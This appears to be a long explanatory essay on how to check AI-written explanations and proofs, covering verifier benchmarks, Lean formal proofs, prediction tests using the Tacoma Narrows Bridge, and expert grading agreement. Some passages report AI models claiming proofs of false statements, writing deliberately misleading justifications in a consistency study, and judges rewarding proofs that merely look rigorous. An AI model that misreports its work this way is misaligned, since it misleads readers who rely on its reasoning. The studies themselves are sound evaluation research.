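| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench at finding the first wrong step, so success on easier problems was a poor predictor of success here.

The weak verifiers failed mostly by accepting wrong steps. The published scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 97% of the right steps but caught only about 44% of the wrong ones, and that Llama accepted 98% and caught 10%. Approval from a verifier like this is very weak evidence that a step is right. In one case, a model stated a general result but proved it only for a single input, and the verifier accepted the step without mentioning the gap. Prose explanations often have the same gap, with only one striking example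 to support a general rule.

Letting a verifier reason for longer helped. gpt-oss-120B's score for judging every step rose from 61.5 at its lowest effort setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among many quick attempts by a smaller model barely changed the result, perhaps because the attempts all miss the same gaps. The strongest verifiers also got better at finding the first error when they had to judge every step instead of just naming the first wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8 with this change, although several weaker models got worse.

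Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to find, and Gemini may not be especially bad at spotting its own mistakes.

### Grading whole proofs

A reader deciding whether to believe an argument needs a verdict on the whole of it. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges, language models that grade other models' text, with 48 human experts on more than 1,300 proofs of late undergraduate or early graduate problems. A proof passed if it was logically complete apart from minor gaps in the writing, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

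GPT-5.2 Pro, the best of the seven judges, still passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, while Llama 4 Maverick, the worst, passed 74.8%. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of all the proofs, and about one in six of those was flawed. DeepSeek-V3 was almost as good at catching flawed proofs but rejected 12.3% of the correct ones.

Judges tended to be too generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, but several were too harsh in complex analysis, where human experts accept standard steps without comment. Two of the judges also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. The correlations were small (about 0.16), but they suggest that a proof can earn marks just by looking rigorous, much as fluent writing sways human readers.

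More detailed instructions did not bring GPT-5.2 Pro's scores closer to the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues gave the model a second set of grading criteria, which told it to penalise proofs that used advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its scores and the experts' was 0.69 with the original criteria and 0.67 with the new ones. This is a weak test of instructions in general, because the experts had graded by the original criteria, so following the new ones could have made the model agree with them less.

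*LemmaBench* (2026) found similar error rates in research mathematics. Of the proofs that an AI judge accepted, expert mathematicians confirmed between 67% and 83%, depending on the model that wrote them. The experts reviewed only 44 proofs, so the range is rough. The project also tried accepting a proof only if the judge approved every step, but the judge then rejected proofs over imprecisions that a mathematician would ignore. As with splitting a sentence into more claims, each extra verdict adds a chance of rejecting something true.

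In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing each error to cost a certain number of marks out of seven. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect), was 0.76.

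When models received a correct solution and a marking scheme, their agreement with the human grades stayed below 0.70. Without these aids, no model exceeded 0.53. Readers who ask a model whether an explanation is right usually have no trusted explanation to give it, so the model has to work out the correct argument itself.

Ospanov and colleagues improved the grading by having a model argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judge how fair those arguments were. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.46, its best result with a majority vote, to 0.63, but made no difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method also needs a correct solution and a marking scheme.

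Newer models have since overtaken most of these judges, and there is some evidence that they are more honest about their own arguments. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that asks a model to prove a statement that recent research has shown to be false. In March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved such statements. In the harder August edition, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed a proof. The model identified the statement as false in 77 responses and reported being unable to prove it in the other 91.

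This behaviour isn't universal. A model that always declined would score 66.7% on the test, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8% in October. The test measures whether a model will write a false proof, not whether it can find the flaw in someone else's. The two abilities are probably related, but that alone isn't enough reason to adjust the figures for judges upward.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

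Many checks cover only the final answer, because comparing two numbers is easy, but they can miss errors in the reasoning. Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, the share labeled as containing a wrong step rose steeply with problem difficulty.

| Source of problems | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
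| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% |

The solutions came from open models from 2024, and newer models will make fewer errors on the same problems. The pattern may well return when a model is given problems that are hard for it.

The conclusion of an explanation often can't show whether the explanation is accurate, because the reader already knows it. Someone who asks why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell knows that it fell, and every explanation, right or wrong, will end with the collapse. The only evidence of an explanation's quality is therefore in its reasoning.

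*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models could detect bad reasoning behind a correct answer. Each model was first told to answer a question correctly but justify the answer with a wrong explanation, without hinting at the error. In one example from the instructions, 2 + 2 is 4 because adding them gives five, "due to carrying the extra unit". In a separate request, the same model was then shown its own text and had to judge whether the answer was right but the reasoning incorrect or misleading.

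The models answered yes 79% of the time. A coin toss would agree half the time, so the researchers rescale this to 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.90, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 0.33, and GPT-5 did no better than chance, at −0.05.

The models had more trouble recognizing incomplete reasoning. They wrote correct answers with a key step missing, for example that 11 must be the prime number in a list because it isn't divisible by 2 or 3. When they saw these answers again, they agreed only 46% of the time that the reasoning was incomplete, slightly worse than chance. A model checking an explanation may fill in the gaps without noticing, as a knowledgeable reader does.

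These scores measure whether a model is consistent with itself, so they don't directly show how often it catches errors. A "no" answer may mean that the model missed the flaw or that the explanation it wrote had no flaw. A model that tends to answer "yes" will score well even if it checks nothing. The deliberate errors may also be cruder than the ones models make by accident.

A model's agreement with itself is a doubtful sign of accuracy. Using a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after accounting for the models' medical test scores. The study covered only ten models, and the association holds between models, not between topics within one model. It is still a reason to have a different model or a person check the reasoning.

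### Hiding the conclusion

Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, used a test that anyone can copy. They removed the final answer from a model's reasoning and asked evaluators which answer the remaining text supported, with "inconclusive" as an option. Because the evaluators didn't know the model's answer, they couldn't read it into the text. If an evaluator picked a different answer from the model's, the reasoning did not support the model's conclusion.

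The questions were multiple-choice, mostly about history and politics. An AI judge applied the test to about 66,000 answers from six models in six languages. Depending on the model, the reasoning failed to support the answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of cases in English and 8.5% to 13.3% in Korean. The rates were several times higher among wrong answers, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign, but most wrong answers still passed the test.

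The bridge explanation would pass too, despite its false premise. A reader who saw only that vortices struck the deck at its natural frequency would correctly guess that the next word is "resonated". The test can only detect conclusions that don't follow from their premises.

Ovalle and colleagues also had people judge the reasoning directly. Two annotators agreed 80% of the time on which answer a text supported (kappa 0.70), but only 69.7% of the time on whether the reasoning was logically coherent (kappa 0.39). The study collected just 72 annotations, so neither figure is precise. The gap still makes sense, because judging coherence is a less narrow task in which each person has to decide how large a jump is too large.

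That disagreement limits what anyone can expect of an automatic verifier for ordinary prose. If careful people differ on whether a step follows, the reference labels are uncertain, and a verifier trained on them will learn the habits of the people who labeled them. The judge in this study matched the human consensus on logical coherence in 17 of 24 cases (70.8%), about as often as the two people matched each other.

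Most work on step-by-step checking has avoided the problem by staying with mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that when a model combines reasoning with retrieved documents, a verifier must check both whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether the documents support it. A step can pass either check and fail the other. *BioPRM* (2026) extends step verifiers to laboratory protocols in biology. It judges each step, labels the kind of error and separately judges the whole protocol. Protocols are still more orderly than most explanations, because their steps come in a fixed sequence and each one depends on materials from earlier steps.

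### What a machine can check

Some steps can be checked without anyone's judgement. A calculator gives −0.88 for cos 208° and +0.88 for cos(−28°), which refutes step 3 of the ProcessBench example. Readers can also recompute any figures in an explanation and use a program to run any procedure it describes. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the advantage of a programmed check is that it tests whether a step is correct, while a learned verifier predicts whether it is.

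The program tests only what someone wrote it to test. Suppose a model uses the formula for forced resonance to calculate how fast the swings of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge deck grew. Running the code again will reproduce the number, even though the formula doesn't describe what happened to the bridge. Recalculation is good for finding arithmetic errors, but it doesn't show whether the calculation was the right one to do.

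A formal proof extends machine checking from calculations to deductions. Its author writes the statement and every step in a language with exact rules, so that a program can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a small example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A:

1. Assume A.
2. Assume B as well.
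3. A is still true, by line 1.
4. So B implies A, by lines 2 and 3.

Dropping the first assumption then gives the full statement. Real proofs can run to thousands of lines, but the checking works the same way. Lean is the best-known program for writing and checking such proofs. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms the proof uses, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it or how convincing it sounds.

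In ArXivLean, Dekoninck and colleagues test models on new results from research papers. Each problem gives a statement in ordinary mathematical English and a formal version of it, and the model has to write a proof that Lean accepts. In the September 2026 edition, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% of the 53 statements and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 35.8%. The researchers had already removed results that would be impractical to formalise, and without that selection models score near zero. On other research questions that ask only for a final answer, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 91.5% that month. Formal proof is therefore a strict check, but it is still hard to obtain for much of research mathematics.

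The certificate covers the formal statement, and someone has to check that this statement means the same as the prose. One result that Dekoninck and colleagues included in the June 2026 edition shows how easily the two could differ in meaning.

The result is about kissing arrangements, which are sets of equal balls that all touch one central ball of the same size without overlapping. It states that twelve-dimensional space allows infinitely many arrangements of 840 balls, none of which is a rotated or reflected copy of another. If the person writing the formal version forgot the condition about copies, the statement would be almost trivial, because rotating a single arrangement would give infinitely many. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would not be the one in the paper.

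ArXivLean guards against this in two ways. A separate program makes sure that the model hasn't altered the meaning of the formal statement it received, and a researcher with experience in Lean compares that statement with the claim in the paper. The researcher could still make a mistake, since the comparison relies on human judgement, but it takes much less work than checking the proof because a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter.

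Lean doesn't check the prose explanation of a proof either. A model could produce a correct formal proof with a summary that names the wrong key idea or describes an argument the proof never uses. The summary would then mislead readers about why the theorem is true, even though the theorem has been proved. To check the summary, someone has to compare it with the intermediate results in the formal proof and see whether the proof uses them the way the summary says.

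A formal proof can show that an explanation of the physical world is valid, but not that it is sound. For example, Lean could certify from the equation for a twisting deck that any twist, however small, will grow if there is no outside force and the total damping is negative. It could not certify the premise that the Tacoma Narrows deck had negative damping in a wind of about 40 miles per hour, which came from wind-tunnel tests.

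## Testing an explanation by its predictions

Measurements were needed to establish that the Tacoma Narrows deck had negative damping, and they can also test whole explanations. The checker works out a prediction that should be true if the explanation is right and false if it is wrong, then tests it. This can expose an error that many respectable sources repeat, because the checker compares the explanation with an outcome instead of with another account.

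### Predictions that separate rival explanations

A prediction is useful only if a rival explanation predicts something else. If the bridge resonated, its deck should have swung in the wind, with the swings growing until the deck broke. All of that happened, but it should also have happened if the deck was self-excited, so it doesn't favor either explanation.

Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, makes this exact. Let $R$ be the resonance account, $T$ the account based on self-excited twisting, and $E$ an observation:

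$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(T \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(T)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid T)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the observation is under each account. If it is equally likely under both, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose a reader of the old textbooks starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favor of resonance, then finds an observation that is 30 times as likely under self-excitation. The odds in favor of resonance become 3 × 1/30, or 1 to 10.

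A checker therefore needs at least one rival explanation in mind before looking for evidence. It also helps to write down what each explanation predicts before looking up the result, because it is easy to reinterpret a vague explanation to fit the result afterwards.

### The vortex frequency

If vortices shed by the wind made the deck resonate, they must have struck it at about the rate at which it twisted. The rate at which a blunt object sheds vortices is

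$$f = \frac{S\,U}{D}$$

$U$ is the wind speed, $D$ is the depth of the object facing the wind, and $S$ is the Strouhal number, which depends mainly on the object's shape. Cheruku (2018), in *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie*, gives a Strouhal number of 0.11, a wind of 42 miles per hour (61.6 feet per second) and girders 8 feet deep:

$$f = \frac{0.11 \times 61.6}{8} \approx 0.85 \text{ cycles per second}$$

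Cheruku rounds this to 1 cycle per second, and Billah and Scanlan's 1991 correction of the textbooks gives about the same figure. The deck twisted at about 0.2 cycles per second, so the vortices came at least four times too fast. Their effect would have been like pushing a child's swing four times in each back-and-forth, so that some pushes cancel others. Checking the dates and the wind speed would not have revealed this mismatch, because they are the same in both accounts.

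A wrong input can also cause a mismatch, but here it would have to be very wrong. The vortices would match the twisting only if the wind had blown at about 10 miles per hour. The Strouhal number also has independent support. Song, Kim and colleagues simulated the air flowing past a stationary deck and got 0.111 (*Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, 2022).

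The observed rate needs checking too. The twisting in the well-known videos runs at 18 cycles per minute, but Burt Farquharson, an engineering professor who timed it in person with a stopwatch, measured 12. Olson and colleagues traced the difference to a conversion error that made this part of the film play 50% too fast. Even the incorrect rate of 18 cycles per minute, or 0.3 per second, is far below 0.85 per second.

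The result also depends on which motion the checker compares with the vortices. Until about ten that morning, the deck was bouncing up and down about 0.6 times per second, which is much closer to the calculated rate. In the simulation by Song and colleagues, vortex shedding did set off the bouncing. But the twisting broke the bridge, so a checker who compared the vortices with the bouncing might have wrongly decided that the explanation was roughly right.

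Some evidence fits both explanations, even though it seems to support resonance. Green and Unruh describe film in which dust from the breaking concrete shows a large vortex crossing the deck in time with the deck's twisting. Resonance would produce this match, but a twisting deck also creates vortices at the rate it twists, whatever started the motion. Testing the resonance account therefore requires the rate at which vortices form on a stationary deck.

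If the twisting is self-excited, it should grow once the wind passes a critical speed, and the effect should strengthen as the wind rises further, whereas ordinary resonance should peak near one wind speed and weaken above it. Wind-tunnel tests favored self-excitation because, according to Green and Unruh, the negative damping grew roughly in proportion to the wind speed above the critical speed.

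Song and colleagues' results put the critical speed at roughly 20 miles per hour, about half the wind speed on the day of the collapse. But Cheruku mentions reports that the bridge was sometimes motionless in winds of up to 35 miles per hour. The simulation left out the bridge's own damping and assumed the wind blew straight across the deck, so its critical speed may be too low for many real winds. The reports don't support the vortex explanation, but they show that the better explanation doesn't fit every observation neatly either.

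### Predicting a model's answers

When a model explains its own answer, a checker can test the explanation by asking the model more questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, developed this test for free-form explanations and called the property it measures counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly. If the model says they can't, its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers.

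The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Another model writes related questions, known as counterfactuals.
3. A reader uses the explanation to predict the first model's answer to each new question, and skips any question for which the explanation implies no answer.
4. The researchers ask the first model those questions and count the correct predictions.

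The score, simulation precision, is

$$\text{simulation precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbb{1}[\,h(x) = o(x)\,]$$

$C$ is the set of new questions for which the reader predicted the model's answer, $h(x)$ is that prediction, and $o(x)$ is the model's actual answer. An explanation could score well by applying only to near-copies of the original question, so Chen and colleagues also measured generality, which is higher when the new questions differ more from each other.

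On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, simulation precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its reasoning before or after the answer. To check the method, the researchers also made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

An explanation's simulation precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with raters' judgments of its plausibility, although the raters' scores had a correlation of 0.39 with each other. In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it said no. The facts in the explanation were right, so looking them up would not have exposed the inconsistency.

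This test measures whether an explanation is faithful to the model, not whether it is accurate about the world. A model that consistently applied the resonance explanation could have perfect simulation precision and still be wrong about every bridge.

High simulation precision can also be misleading because readers might have guessed the answers without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore asks for two predictions. The predictor makes the first after seeing the original question, the model's answer and the new question, and the second after also seeing the explanation. If accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, the explanation has added only 5 percentage points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two-stage design with people and AI judges.

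Later findings are mixed. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested models' explanations of how their input would have to change for their answer to change. They concluded that models still do rather poorly, according to *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025). But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a 2026 paper subtitled *LLM self-explanations help predict model behavior*. Both findings could be right, since an explanation can improve a reader's guesses about a model's behaviour even if the model can't identify exactly what would change its answer.

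*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* also points out that the 2025 test is sound only for models that always give the same answer to the same input. Most chatbots don't, so a single failed prediction may be due to chance. A reader who tries the test can reduce this risk by asking each new question several times.

### Computing the right answer

In small artificial worlds, a program can calculate what an explanation should contain. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) did this for explanations of automated policies, which are rules that choose an action in each situation, such as releasing a certain amount of water from a dam. Many policies are neural networks that people can't read, so developers ask a language model to explain the policies' choices.

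The study used seven simulated tasks, including crossing a slippery grid with holes, scheduling jobs, and getting a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. For each task, a probabilistic model checker, which is a program that examines every state the task can reach, calculated the best possible chance of success:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

$P(s,a,s')$ is the chance that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. $V(s)$ is the highest achievable chance of reaching the goal from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance of reaching it after taking action $a$ in $s$ and then acting as well as possible. A state that already meets the goal has a value of 1.

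Suppose that on the slippery grid, moving right works 80% of the time and slips up or down 10% of the time each. If the chance of reaching the goal is 0.9 from the square to the right, 0.5 from the square above and 0 from the square below (a hole), then moving right gives a chance of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.77. If moving up gives a chance of 0.81, the explanation that the policy moved right "because that was the best way to reach the goal" is false.

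Gross and Spieker asked three open models about facts of this kind, such as which action was best or whether a group of states included a dead end. They favored questions that their scoring method rated difficult.

| Answers from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, a reasoning model | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B, a mid-size model | 0.70 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters | 0.43 |

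The smallest model scored below random guessing only on the questions selected for difficulty. On randomly selected questions, it scored 0.55, while random guessing scored 0.54.

The averages combine very different scores on individual tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river crossing but only 0.59 on job scheduling, where random guessing scored 0.53. The river crossing is a famous puzzle, so the model may have learned the solution in training. Scores varied so much across the seven tasks that an average is a poor guide to how a model would do on another task. This weakens Gross and Spieker's suggestion that their results indicate how far to trust the same models where no exact check exists.

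The models also gave short answers in a fixed format, not full explanations. A model must get these facts right to explain a policy's choices reliably, but it could still be wrong about why a particular policy acted as it did, especially if the policy chose badly.

### Passing an explanation to another model

Another test is whether an explanation leads other models to the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, took the reasoning that one model had written, removed any statement of the answer, and gave it to other models as if it were their own. They used five open models and 100 questions that required calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes.

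Sharing reasoning raised the rate at which two models gave the same answer from 25% to 66%. But their average accuracy rose only from 29% with no reasoning to 40% with the most helpful shared reasoning. Two models can't both be right more often than they are right on average, so they must have agreed on a wrong answer at least 26% of the time.

Bad reasoning also made better models less accurate. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the questions right with no reasoning, but only 24% when it received reasoning from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When Pal and colleagues trained another small model further on these medical questions, agreement among the five models given its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed about the same (29%, compared with 30%).

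Agreement therefore shows only that the text leads its readers to a particular conclusion, which a clear but mistaken argument can do as well as a sound one. Models trained on similar text may also share misconceptions. The bridge explanation would probably pass this test, as it would the test that hides the conclusion.

People may favor such explanations too. Fifteen researchers in computing or healthcare rated reasoning from four set-ups, and their ratings followed agreement between models more closely than they followed accuracy. Four set-ups are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to count agreement between models and high ratings from people as separate evidence.

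### When predictions can't decide

All of these tests need an outcome that someone can observe or compute. *Explanation as Evaluation*, by Groth, Cochez and colleagues, gives the example of predicting sea surface temperatures, where the decisive experiment would be impractical and probably unethical. A simulation can stand in for the experiment, but it leaves out detail. An explanation that predicted well in the past may also fail later. For example, extending the trend of the previous four decades in a straight line would have missed much of the change in sea surface temperature in 2023 and 2024.

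For such cases, Groth and colleagues propose judging an AI system by the quality of its explanations, including how sound, clear and persuasive they are. Soundness is worth checking by any available means, but persuasiveness is a poor substitute for checking a prediction against an outcome. In Chen and colleagues' study, an explanation's plausibility had little to do with its simulation precision.

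Several explanations may fit the same outcome, and an explanation can pass one test but fail another. Green and Unruh discuss a model by the engineer Allan Larsen in which vortices drifting across a bridge's deck add energy to its twisting. The model gives the right critical wind speed, but the energy it predicts at higher speeds doesn't match the measurements.

A reader can separate explanations that fit the same outcome by looking for another prediction on which they differ. Engineers still dispute what set off the twisting, and one revived version of the resonance account also fits its sudden start. It predicts that the cables go slack as one side of the deck rises, which lets a steady rhythmic force push the deck abruptly from small swings to large ones. But Farquharson, who walked out onto the twisting bridge, reported that the cables were not slack.

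After the prediction failed, supporters of the account suggested another way for the deck to make the same jump without slack cables. Green and Unruh's main objection is that these models assume a force with whatever rhythm and strength will produce the observed motion. The supporters would have to say where that force came from before anyone could look for it.

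## Comparing explanations with expert judgement

When testing predictions can't settle whether an explanation is right, evaluators usually ask experts in the subject. How reliable the experts' judgement is depends on the grading task and on how often equally qualified experts would disagree.

### Four ways to grade an explanation

The quickest task is an overall rating, in which an expert reads the explanation and gives it a mark or says whether it is acceptable. The mark can reflect anything the expert notices, including a bad link or an omission, but it doesn't show what was wrong. Each expert also has to decide how much a fault matters. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), two reviewers graded the same 120 outputs. They agreed on whether there was a major clinical defect in 90.0% of the outputs, but agreed on overall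 acceptability in only 74.2%. Part of the gap comes from the number of options (three for defects, five for acceptability), though the answer to a narrower question probably also depends less on personal taste.

In a comparison, the expert sees two explanations of the same thing and picks the better one. This can reveal differences too small to change a mark, and nobody has to decide what a 4 out of 5 means. But the chosen explanation can still be wrong. An expert choosing between the bridge explanation and one that blamed an earthquake would choose resonance, even though that is also wrong.

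Experts can also go through the text and mark each error, as the mathematicians did for ProcessBench. This shows exactly where an explanation fails, so other people can check the objection. The work is slow, and a grader looking for errors on the page can easily overlook what the explanation leaves out, such as the twisting of the deck.

In the remaining design, experts write a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, often called a rubric, before anyone reads an explanation. Graders then decide whether the text meets each one. In HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025, a criterion can be worth from −10 to +10 points. A rubric for the bridge might give 8 points for naming self-excited twisting, 5 for the switch from bouncing to twisting and 2 for the right date and wind speed, and take away 8 for blaming resonance. The worked example would score 2 − 8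 = −6 out of 15, although three of its five claims are true.

A list of criteria catches omissions and gives the main point its proper weight, but it misses errors its writers didn't foresee. An explanation that described the twisting correctly but wrongly placed the bridge in Oregon would lose no points under this list.

If graders simply add up the criteria an explanation meets, it can make up for a wrong cause with minor points. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes, counts a case as a success only if it passes every checkpoint. An all-or-nothing rule like this prevents minor points from offsetting a wrong cause, but it penalizes a trivial error as heavily as a serious one.

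Graders in any task should not know who wrote the text. Someone who distrusts AI may look harder for faults in text labelled as AI-generated, and an admirer of a particular model may check its text less carefully. Graders should also give their grades before seeing anyone else's. An expert who sees another's grade first may defer to it, in which case their agreement is little more than one opinion.

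Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, used a sensible version of this for one of their test sets. Four physicians graded independently without knowing the source, the majority decided, and a fifth physician, also blinded, settled ties. This method still can't remove a mistake that all the graders share, as when both raters in the study by Sadi and colleagues misapplied a marking rule.

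### Measuring agreement with kappa

Suppose that two experts each accept or reject 100 explanations, with this result:

| | Expert B accepts | Expert B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Expert A rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, which sounds good. But both accept most explanations, so they would often agree even if they graded at random. If each accepted 80% without reading anything, they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and so agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they actually covered:

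$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In the table, 0.375 is a fairer description than 80% because expert B rejected only half of the 20 explanations that expert A rejected.

Kappa can also look too low. Suppose the explanations are better, so both experts accept 88, both reject 2, and they split evenly on the other 10. Their raw agreement rises to 90%, but chance agreement rises to 87%, and kappa falls to 0.23. Vladika and colleagues ran into this problem when four physicians judged whether a program's verdicts on claims were correct. All four agreed in 85% of cases, yet a version of kappa for several graders was only 0.16. The paper calls the low score an artifact, because nearly all the verdicts were correct.

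That explanation is fair, but the low kappa is still a reason for caution. The physicians agreed mostly on correct verdicts, which is weak evidence that they would spot the same incorrect ones. A study of rare errors should therefore report how often graders agree on which verdicts to reject, alongside kappa and raw percentage agreement.

### What expert graders have found

Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertQA*, had 484 experts from 32 fields write questions about their own subjects and then evaluate models' answers. This produced a set of 2,177 questions with checked answers and sources. People who write a question are good graders because they know what a useful answer would contain. However, if only they judge the answer, there is no second grade to compare theirs with. The lack of a second grade matters here because Seo and colleagues, in a later review, overturned many of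 the set's "unsupported" labels.

The largest test of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, slant added by the assistant, and context.

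The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. This figure includes answers that had correct facts but a bad or missing source, so it is not an error rate, though it is often taken for one. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mainly because 72% had one with sourcing, a cause that an overall rating would not have shown.

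Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant issues, compared with 46% of answers about how Donald Trump's tariffs were calculated. But answers to another simple question, the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, were among the worst at 47%, probably because the figure kept changing.

The journalists who graded the answers were well placed to notice a misused source, because each question asked the assistant to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible. But their employers compete with AI assistants for readers, and the EBU is asking regulators to act, so the result would be more convincing if the graders had no stake in it.

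The study was the second round of a project the BBC began alone. Only the BBC's own results can be compared between rounds, and in those the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the work on a rolling basis. The assistants have changed a great deal since the study, so its percentages describe the models of mid-2025, not current ones.

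HealthBench has the most detailed data on how much experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians decided whether an answer met a given criterion. Most cases had two graders, and the graders split on 22.5% of cases. The physicians judged the criterion met 77.0% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.36 by the same rough calculation as above, almost the same as in the worked case. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote HealthBench's own range for agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%. That range must use a different measure, since the physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases overall.

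Replacing a few harsh or lenient graders would hardly help. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Missing information made more difference. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out relevant details or was unclear, compared with 13.2% where a separate group of physicians had found no uncertainty. Someone who commissions expert grades can therefore reduce disagreement a little by giving the graders the full question and its context. Most of it would remain, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. (Disagreement that reflects a real lack of one right answer is the subject of a later section.)

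Some disagreement may arise because the same expert judges the same case differently on different occasions. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same borderline breast biopsy twice and reached the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how large this effect is there.

### What raises trust and what raises accuracy

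Experts also use AI explanations in their own work, and their trust in an explanation can be mistaken for a judgement that it is accurate. In a 2026 randomised trial, Adams, Marx and colleagues showed 356 clinicians treatment recommendations from an AI system. Some recommendations came with a list of separate claims, each linked to the medical guideline behind it. This raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect size, the difference between the average ratings divided by their typical spread, was 0.94, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional explanations.

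This result measures the clinicians' trust, but doesn't show whether they trusted correct recommendations more than incorrect ones. Vladika and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the trust trial, measured how accurate this kind of checking is. Their program splits an answer into claims, compares each with guidelines, and rewrites those it judges false.

| Questions | Wrong claims caught | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
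|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (used to tune the program) | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital's cancer board | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

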